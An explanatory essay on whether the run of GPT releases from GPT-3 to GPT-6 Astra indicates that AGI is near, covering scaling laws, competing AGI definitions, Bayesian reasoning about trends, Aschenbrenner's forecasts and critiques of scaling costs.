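# Whether the Progression from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to GPT-5 Is a Sign That AGI Is Near

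## The GPT models, what AGI means, and when a trend counts as a sign

GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer", is a series of language models from OpenAI. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Many people take this progression as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, is near. Whether they are right depends partly on what OpenAI changed between one model and the next. It also depends on what they mean by AGI, since people use the term differently, and on whether a run of better models would have been less likely if AGI were far off, because only then is the run a sign that AGI is near. The argument often skips both questions.

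### How OpenAI makes a GPT model

A GPT model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. Common words are usually one token and rare words several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers in this calculation. Software picks one of the possible tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again to get the next. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the series, reports that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and could process up to 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 English words.

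The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a very large collection of text and predicts the next token at each point. The penalty for each prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The training program calculates how to adjust each parameter to make the penalty slightly smaller, makes the adjustments, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. The model learns grammar and facts this way, without anyone programming them in, because they improve its predictions. For example, encoding the capital of Mongolia in the parameters lowers the penalty on sentences that name it.

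Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in the final training run. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections, so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For GPT-3, which was trained on about 300 billion tokens, this is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that the average penalty falls along a smooth curve as parameters, text and compute grow. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law. It predicts the model's error at guessing text, but it is little help in predicting which abilities a given error will bring.

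A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which may not help the user. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers address this in post-training, which covers everything they do to the model after pretraining. In OpenAI's InstructGPT work of 2022, people wrote sample answers for the model to imitate (instruction tuning). Other people ranked competing answers, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the first model toward answers that the second one scored highly. GPT-3's users had to show it a pattern to continue, but after instruction tuning, as Afridi and colleagues point out, users could simply tell the assistant what they wanted.

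Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that can be graded automatically. Typically, the model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, a grader checks the answer or runs the code, and training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. A task packaged with its grader is called an RL environment. Models that get enough of this training become reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, describes models that produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer and learn to try different strategies and recognize mistakes. Their performance depends on how long they work, so OpenAI reports GPT-5.6's results as curves over levels of reasoning effort instead of single scores. This makes generations harder to compare, because GPT-4 answered straight away and the difference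 between its results and GPT-5.6's reflects both a better model and more time spent reasoning.

The models are also hard to compare because OpenAI published GPT-3's size and training recipe in a research paper but has published less and less since. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a sentence about diverse, filtered data and a paragraph on reasoning that repeats the GPT-5.6 card almost word for word. Neither card's training section gives a parameter count or a number of tokens. Anyone comparing the sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-6 therefore has a published figure for GPT-3 and an outsider's estimate for GPT-6.

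### The releases from GPT-3 to GPT-6.2

| Release | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | One large text model did many different tasks from a few examples in the prompt |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Took images as well as text; scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | OpenAI's largest chat model to that date, with more pretraining and no reasoning stage |
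| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Joined a quick model to a reasoning model, with a router to choose between them |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Carried longer and messier jobs through on a computer, across several tools |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 (limited preview) | A higher maximum of reasoning effort, and a mode that shares work among subagents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's largest training run; faster and more accurate use of ordinary software |
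| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | Better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens |

A generation usually means a whole-number release, such as GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-5 or GPT-6. OpenAI chooses these labels, and they do not mark equal steps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) presented a step forward in scaling up pretraining, the sort of change that had separated GPT-4 from GPT-3, yet the model got only a half number. GPT-5 got a whole number, although OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a system of several models, in which a router sends most questions to an efficient model and harder ones to a deeper reasoning model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) uses a new scheme, in which the number identifies a model's generation and names such as Sol and Luna identify tiers of capability within it. That would make GPT-5.6 a generation in its own right, and OpenAI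 subtitled the announcement "a next-generation model".

The kind of novelty also changed. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were new in what they could answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) instead promoted the model's ability to finish work with little supervision. A user hands over a task in several parts, and the model plans, uses tools and checks the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* extends this to form-filling, spreadsheets and software testing done on screen, and credits research in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasized cost as much as ability.

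OpenAI has been releasing whole-numbered GPT models at shorter intervals. Nearly three years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, nearly two and a half between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and about thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6. These shrinking gaps do not by themselves show that progress is accelerating, because OpenAI also released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 between GPT-5 and GPT-6. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, released ten weeks earlier, covers a much shorter period than comparing it with GPT-5, so the two comparisons can give opposite impressions of whether the series is slowing down.

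### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). A system meets this definition if it does most of the work people get paid for, does it better than they do, and does it largely by itself, regardless of how it works internally.

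In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems by level because they thought a single threshold for AGI would hide more than it showed. Their scheme rates a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. Performance runs from level 0 (no AI) through Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), Competent (at least the median skilled adult), Expert (the 90th percentile) and Virtuoso (the 99th) to Superhuman (better than everyone). A system can perform very well and still be narrow. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman at a narrow task, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging at general ones. General tasks are non-physical and include learning new skills. Autonomy has a separate scale, since a very capable system may still be used only as a tool. Morris and colleagues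 thought Competent AGI was closest to what most earlier writers had meant by "AGI".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes a third approach, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, on which many intelligence tests are based. It draws ten abilities from the theory, each worth 10% of the total score, and counts a score of 100% as AGI. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing new long-term memories, retrieving them accurately, vision, hearing, and speed.

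| | OpenAI's Charter | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | The people who now do the work | Skilled adults, by percentile | A well-educated adult |
| Range | Most economically valuable work | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Ten cognitive abilities |
| Outcome | Yes or no | A level from 0 to 5 | A score from 0 to 100% |
| Autonomy | Required | Rated on a separate scale | Not a separate requirement |

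The three definitions can disagree about the same model. A system might do most paid work better than people do, by itself, but be unable to retain anything new after training, so that it relies on notes it writes to a file and rereads later. Under the Charter this system is AGI because it does the work, but under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues it is not, because a zero for storing long-term memories caps its score at 90%. OpenAI describes a similar use of notes by Astra, which can keep them from one stretch of work to the next in the coding tool Codex and search the earlier ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds for a missing ability "capability contortions", and they gave GPT-5 a zero for memory storage.

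Conversely, a model that equalled a well-educated adult on all ten abilities would score 100% but might still fail the Charter's test by a wide margin. Well-educated adults are generally no better than electricians at wiring houses or tax lawyers at tax law. They could learn some of those trades, given years, but the Charter requires systems that outperform the people already working in them. Its wording also doesn't exclude physical work, as the other two schemes do.

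In Morris and colleagues' scheme, AI had already reached the lowest level of general AI, Emerging AGI, by 2023, so someone who uses "AGI" to mean that level can truthfully say it arrived years ago. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believes the company has reached AGI and, as Fried reports, left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. His claim is hard to check until someone specifies which definition applies.

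### What makes a trend a sign

A run of steadily better GPT models is a sign that AGI is near only if such a run is more likely when AGI is near than when it is far. Smoke is a sign of fire because it is common where there is fire and rare where there is none. Oxygen is present at every fire, but it is not a sign of fire because it is also present where there is none. Likewise, it is not enough to argue that steady improvement is what one would expect if AGI were near, since one might expect it just as much if AGI were far.

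Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic:

P(near | run) = P(run | near) × P(near) ÷ [P(run | near) × P(near) + P(run | far) × P(far)]

In an example with invented numbers, someone who has not yet looked at the GPT models gives a 20% chance that AGI, on some fixed definition, will arrive within five years. They think a run of improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-6 had a 90% chance of occurring if AGI is that near, and a 60% chance if it is not. Out of 100 possible worlds, AGI is near in 20, and 18 of those show the run. Of the other 80, 48 also show it. AGI is therefore near in 18 of the 66 worlds with the run, or about 27%. The run raises the probability from 20% to about 27%, so it is a sign that AGI is near, but a weak one.

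The result depends heavily on the 60% figure, the assumed share of far-off worlds that show the run. If that figure were 10%, only 8 of the 80 far-off worlds would show the run, and the probability that AGI is near would rise to 18 in 26, or 69%. Someone who thinks a method with no route to AGI would have stalled by now will pick a number near 10%, while someone who thinks language models could keep improving for decades without becoming general will pick 60% or more. They can therefore reach very different probabilities even if they agree on every benchmark score.

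With the first set of invented numbers, a stall would have been stronger evidence than the progress was. The run of progress is missing from 2 of the 20 worlds where AGI is near and 32 of the 80 where it is far, so a stall would have cut the probability that AGI is near from 20% to about 6%. Progress that most people expected changes a sensible estimate only a little, even when it is impressive.

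The later steps from GPT-3 to GPT-6 should count for less than the first, unless something in them was surprising. A largely unchanged company made all of these models, with growing budgets and methods that carried over from one to the next. After GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, another improvement was therefore likely whether AGI was near or far. In the example, the run is 1.5 times as likely if AGI is near (0.9 divided by 0.6). Applying that factor once for each of the three steps would raise the probability that AGI is near from 20% to 46%, but this is valid only if each step is still 1.5 times as likely in the near worlds given the steps before it. The version numbers themselves are not evidence, because OpenAI would have released something called GPT-5 in almost any world in which it stayed in business. If the sequence does carry strong evidence, it comes from particular facts about what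 the models do and how they came to do it that would be hard to explain if AGI were far off.

A trend can be a real sign of progress toward AGI without showing how far away AGI is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models stand at 60 on some scale of ability and gain ten points a year. AGI is two years away if it lies at 80 on that scale and fourteen years away if it lies at 200. The record so far is the same in both cases, so extrapolating to AGI requires knowing where it lies on the scale as well as how fast models are improving.

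Benchmarks do not provide a fixed endpoint for AGI, because the top score only marks where a test's designers stopped. OpenAI lists Astra at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system works out unfamiliar environments, and at 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. Depending on the test, progress could look nearly complete or less than half complete, but a score of 100% on either would not be the same thing as AGI. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is more useful here because it sets the goal at a full score. However, some of its points are harder to gain than others, and a model could quickly reach 90% and then stay there for years because it lacked lasting memory. The Charter's goal may itself change. Once machines do a task cheaply, people pay less for it, so "economically valuable work" increasingly means the work that machines still do badly.

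## The case that the sequence points toward AGI

People who think the GPT series is heading for AGI mostly rest their case on a regularity in how the models have improved, which they extend a few years into the future. The best-known version is *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The argument has four premises:

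1. More effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods) lowers a model's prediction error by a predictable amount.
2. Lower prediction error has brought broader ability.
3. Effective compute will keep growing at about its recent pace.
4. A few more steps of the size already taken will reach human level.

If these premises are all true, AGI is a few generations away, but they don't have equal support. Researchers have measured the relation between compute and error over many orders of magnitude, whereas estimates of how far human level lies above GPT-4 or GPT-6 rest on judgement.

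### What more compute does to prediction error

Shortly before GPT-3 came out, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded the average penalty for each. They found that when developers divide the compute well between model size and data, the penalty L depends on training compute C like this:

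L(C) = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

C₀ is a constant, about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If C rises a hundredfold, L is multiplied by 100^−0.050, or 0.79, so it falls by about 21%. A second hundredfold rise reduces L to 63% of its original value. For GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the formula gives an L, or average penalty, of about 1.77. A model would get the same result if it gave the correct token a probability of 17% every time. With a hundred times the compute, L falls to about 1.40 and the equivalent probability rises to 25%.

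Kaplan and colleagues found that this relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. They saw no sign of the curve flattening at the upper end, but noted that it must flatten before the error reaches zero. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that it remains unclear why the error follows a power law. Anyone who extends the curve is therefore relying on an observed pattern, with no theory to predict where it stops.

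Kaplan's team had advised developers to use extra compute mainly for bigger models. With a hundred times as much compute, a developer would train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice, finding that model size and text should grow equally, by a factor of ten each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about the same compute. By this standard, GPT-3 was much too large for the 300 billion tokens it was trained on.

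Hoffmann's team also used a different formula:

L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the three terms. E is the penalty that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two are the penalties added by having a finite model and by training it on a finite amount of data. With the constants that Hoffmann's team published, a hundredfold rise from GPT-3's compute lowers the total penalty from about 1.96 to 1.83. That is a fall of only 7%, but it halves the part above E, which is 1.69. The improvement can therefore look tiny or large depending on which figure one quotes, and neither figure measures ability.

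### Whether lower error means more ability

A model picks up spelling, grammar and common facts early in training. Much of the avoidable error that remains is in tokens that are hard to guess without knowledge or reasoning. To predict the total at the bottom of an invoice, for example, a model has to add up the items. This is a reason to expect ability to improve as error falls, but it isn't enough to predict which abilities will come or when.

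*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates that problem with tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then their scores jumped. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted the jump. If abilities arrive like this, a smooth error curve is a poor guide to what the next model will do, and new abilities at earlier steps are weak evidence that the next step will bring more.

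*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, the grader gives no partial credit, and the model's errors are independent. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time scores 0.1%. At 70% per token it scores 3%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 98% it scores 82%. The score seems to leap although accuracy per token rose steadily. When the paper rescored the arithmetic problems with partial credit, the improvement became gradual. Aschenbrenner relies on this reply, and adds that OpenAI found a consistent trend in coding performance over six orders of magnitude of compute once it used a suitable metric, the average logarithm of the pass rate.

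The reply counts against the claim that abilities come from nowhere. It is less useful for forecasting, because employers want whole tasks done, and forecasters still have to know how accurate a model must be at each step to do a given job. It does explain how a small drop in the error rate could matter a great deal. If a job has 1,000 steps and any error makes it fail, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step almost never finishes. At 99.9% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.99%, 90%. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents can correct some of their errors, but they suggest that models could go from useless to reliable at long jobs over a fairly short stretch of the curve.

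### Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner compares the models with schoolchildren. GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3, could string together a few plausible sentences but had trouble counting to five, and he puts it at the level of a preschooler. GPT-3 could correct grammar and do very basic arithmetic, like an elementary-school pupil. GPT-4 wrote fairly complicated programs and beat most high-school students on their own exams, so he calls it a smart high-schooler. He then asks what drove this rise and how much more of it is coming. His answer is in orders of magnitude of effective compute, where each one is a tenfold increase:

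| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic progress | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Removed handicaps | From raw text model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

His best guess of five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, is slightly generous. He gives rates of half an order of magnitude a year each for compute and algorithms, which add up to 4.75 orders over the four and three-quarter years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027. But his separate estimates for the two come to only four orders if compute grows by the two he thinks very likely. Reaching five would take a third order of compute, which would require a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. At the bottom of his range, three orders in total,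 the growth factor for effective compute would be 30 to 1,000 times smaller than in the earlier jump.

Aschenbrenner also counts gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. GPT-4, for instance, had to answer at once, like a person forced to solve a hard problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Removing such handicaps can bring large gains even without retraining the underlying model. On a set of agent tasks from the evaluator METR, GPT-4 went from 5% after pretraining alone to 20% in the version OpenAI released, and later to nearly 40% with better post-training and tools. Aschenbrenner expected the largest gain to come from longer thinking. GPT-4 could make good use of hundreds of tokens of reasoning, and he thought later models might use millions, four orders of magnitude more. In the board game Hex, increasing the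 computation used for thinking by about 1.2 orders of magnitude had helped as much as increasing training computation by one. If language models followed the same ratio, four orders of magnitude more thinking would help as much as about three more of training, which he compares to the whole difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

He expects a second jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler, and thinks it would probably lead to models that outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field. By AGI he means a system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. This definition is narrower than one that covers most cognitive work, but he expects such a system to be able to do basically any job that people can do remotely.

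The argument's obvious weakness is that school ages are not a measurement. The age one assigns to GPT-4 depends on which abilities one considers, since it had more legal knowledge than any high-schooler but kept no memory of the previous day's conversation. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, used a different scale, comparing GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert. The two scales place GPT-3 several school years apart. Even if everyone agreed on the ages, the step from high-schooler to leading scientist may not take the same amount of compute as the step from preschooler to high-schooler.

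Aschenbrenner concedes that the comparison is flawed, but he also has evidence that doesn't depend on it. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced the test, expressed doubt that scaling alone could solve it. A computer science PhD student who disliked mathematics had scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad 90%. Models reached 50% by mid-2022 and passed 90% by 2024. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029, and GPT-4 got one about two months later. Experts repeatedly underestimated the models, which supports the second premise well, but these cases don't make it any clearer how far models are from human level across all cognitive work.

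He also has an argument for a near date that doesn't depend on comparing models to schoolchildren or on knowing how far away AGI is. He says that someone who has no idea how much effective compute AGI needs should spread that uncertainty over orders of magnitude of compute rather than over years. He expects developers to add about ten orders of magnitude this decade, while Moore's law at its fastest added 1 to 1.5 per decade. Growth must slow after the early 2030s, because spending on a single cluster can't keep multiplying once it takes up a noticeable share of the economy. This decade therefore covers far more of the range of compute that AGI might need than later decades will.

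Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is equally likely to need any amount up to 15 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4. Scaling up by five orders of magnitude by the end of 2027 would then give a one in three chance of reaching it. If the upper limit were 50 orders, the chance would be one in ten. So the argument still depends on an estimate of how hard AGI is, though a much vaguer one. It also implies, as Aschenbrenner accepts, that AGI may be a long way off if the scale-up of the next five to ten years doesn't produce it.

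He named the limited supply of text as the main threat to the forecast. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, held about 30 trillion after fairly simple removal of duplicates. Training on the same text repeatedly helps for a while, but after about 16 passes further repetition adds almost nothing. He expected AI labs to get around the shortage with synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but admitted a real chance that progress would stall.

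### How the forecasts have done

Aschenbrenner published the essay in June 2024, so more than two of its three and a half years have passed.

| Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models will soon master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions on which the best then scored about 60% | Correct. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.0% |
| Models will learn to reason at length before answering | Correct. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, three months later |
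| Models will use a computer as a person does | Largely correct. Astra scores 72.6% on an offline part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks |
| Open-source developers will find it much harder to compete | Wrong on a broad reading |
| About five more orders of magnitude of effective compute by the end of 2027 | Open |
| Models able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Open |

*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a forum post, is the source of the verdict on open-source developers, but it grants that the claim holds if it covers only the very best models, which are still proprietary. On compute, outside estimates in mid-2025 put the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models somewhat below the level Aschenbrenner projected and xAI's Grok 3 somewhat above it. Whether models are taking over AI research is a large question in itself, and the date he predicted for it is still a year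 away.

The record is worse outside technology. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) counts eight forecasts about technology and infrastructure from the full essay series that had come true by May 2026, and eight others that had failed. The failures include a voluntary merger of AI labs, trillions of dollars from Congress and tighter export controls. These failures are weak evidence against the argument about the GPT models, which never depended on what Congress would do.

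His successes count in its favor, because critics were predicting a plateau in 2024 and he was right that there wouldn't be one. But the most striking successes, long reasoning and computer use, were forecasts about unhobbling, the part of his count that he found hardest to quantify, and no scaling law predicted them. They show that he understood what developers would fix next, which is good evidence that progress would continue but weaker evidence about where it would end. Other forecasters who took AI progress seriously gave later dates for AGI. The *Two-Year Scorecard* lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at about 50% by 2030, and the forecasting group Samotsvety at about 28%.

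### From "sparks" to the "AGI era"

With each generation since GPT-4, someone with a stake in OpenAI has linked the new model to AGI. In March 2023, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, called GPT-4 an early and still incomplete version of an AGI system. The researchers had tried a pre-release version on mathematics, programming, medicine, law and much else, looking for tasks unlikely to have been in its training data. At their request, for example, it drew a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams and proved in rhyme that there are infinitely many primes. The breadth was new, but the evidence was mostly examples the researchers had chosen, and outsiders couldn't repeat the experiments on the same version. The paper also acknowledged that GPT-4 lacked, among other abilities, the ability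 to plan ahead and to learn from experience.

In August 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5 as "a significant step along the path to AGI". The evidence was record scores in mathematics, coding and health. The claim was modest, since a step can be significant even if the path is long. Altman told reporters that the model still lacked something important, the ability to keep learning after release.

Brockman went much further at Astra's launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him telling reporters "I think we're there". Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reports him saying that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he once expected. He also said it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model, and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

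This was not OpenAI's official position. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the company isn't calling Astra AGI. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once had in the company's agreement with Microsoft. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" in a report that M.G. Siegler quotes. Shortly before, Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and also said it was "sort of" here or at least close.

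Brockman mainly cited computer use, where he said Astra is often faster than a person. OpenAI also had results in mathematics. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186. Franzen reports that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra was larger than the jump to Sol from earlier models, judging by tests that OpenAI runs during pretraining. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI hasn't published those tests.

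Astra's 99.9% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 drew the most attention. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published the same day by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, called the model a step change and reported that it needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on that measure. But Astra scored 99.9% with software that lets it keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard software, which gives every model the same simple interface, it scored 62.7%. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), in The Next Web, points out that Sol's 7.8% should be compared with this lower score, which is still an enormous gain.

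ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's reply is the most telling because it had just confirmed the result and was impressed by it.

Broader tests gave Brockman less support. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as Sol, according to The Next Web. Astra hallucinated less and did better on long knowledge-work tasks, but it did worse than Sol on tasks weighted by economic value. That weakens any claim of AGI under OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, though a single index can miss a large gain in one area, such as computer use.

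Some critics objected to the claim itself more than to the scores. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian technology magazine Information Age that he was very confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that no definition was stable enough to judge the claim by, an objection that applies equally to confident claims that Astra isn't AGI.

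When Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But in a passage quoted by gleem in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that multiple reports suggested the model, Astra, was a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and Astra writes down the rules of an unfamiliar game as symbols and reasons with them. A defender of scaling can reply that nobody had to build those symbols into the model.

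The research firm Forrester partly agreed with Brockman. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) argues that independent critics keep raising their standard for AGI, and that several of the ten requirements Marcus set out in a bet look more like superintelligence than AGI.

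## The case that it does not

Few sceptics dispute that GPT models have improved greatly since GPT-3. They doubt that more steps of the same kind will lead to AGI, mainly for three independent reasons. First, each step costs far more than the one before. Second, the models lack abilities that more compute may not supply. Third, AI companies still build skills into their models one job at a time, which would make little sense if the models were about to learn as people do.

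### The cost of each further step

Kaplan's team measured how much error falls as compute rises. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, turned the relation round in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) and asked how much compute a given fall in error requires. The average penalty is proportional to C^−0.05, so:

new compute ÷ old compute = (old penalty ÷ new penalty)²⁰

A 10% cut in the penalty takes about eight times as much compute, and halving it takes about a million times as much (2²⁰). Ord adds that computer scientists rarely see powers above three in problems they consider tractable. The later formula from Hoffmann's team is less favorable to developers, because the penalty levels off as it approaches a floor.

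By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each improvement was noticeable, but in most areas of life people would expect a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources. Part of the models' apparent momentum therefore comes from rapidly rising spending, which can't last. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and the price of compute stays fixed. The next three steps of this size would cost $7 billion, $490 billion and $34 trillion, and the last is more than a quarter of the world's annual economic output.

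The research group Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given result by about three each year. At that rate, a developer with the same chips would gain the equivalent of a 70-fold increase in compute in just under four years. Ord replies that such reductions don't change the shape of the curve, since the following step still takes another factor of 70. He is right about the curve, but four more years of reductions could cover that factor too, if researchers can keep finding them without ever larger experiments. This part of his argument gives a reason to expect slower progress once budgets stop growing, but doesn't show that progress would stop.

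Reasoning models let developers use compute in two new ways. They could do more reinforcement learning before release, and they could have the model think longer about each question. Ord examined both in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), starting from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. The graphs showed o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

1. With 100 times as much thinking, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain.
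2. Earlier research suggested that about 1,000 times as much thinking is worth 100 times as much pretraining, which is roughly one GPT generation.
3. Since 1,000 is three orders of magnitude, a generation's gain from reinforcement learning alone would take six, or a million times as much.

The early gains took little extra compute because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If it added 1% to the compute used to train o1, then the tenfold increase for o3 brought the extra to only 10%. But in July 2025 xAI showed a chart in which Grok 4's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its pretraining. From that point, ten times as much reinforcement learning requires 5.5 times as much compute for the whole training run. A further millionfold increase would mean replacing every chip in Grok 4's 200,000-chip data center with five data centers of the same size.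 The training run would use as much electricity as the world uses in five years.

The million is a rough figure, because OpenAI's graphs had no numbers on the compute axis and the scores come mostly from one kind of mathematics problem. It also depends heavily on the second step. In the Hex experiments that Aschenbrenner cites, 100 times as much training was equivalent to about 250 times as much thinking, and with that ratio the answer falls to about 60,000. Even then, developers would need eight years to reach that increase at Epoch AI's rate of fourfold growth in training compute a year. The conclusion therefore holds even if the estimate is far off, provided that reinforcement learning methods stay as inefficient as they were in 2025.

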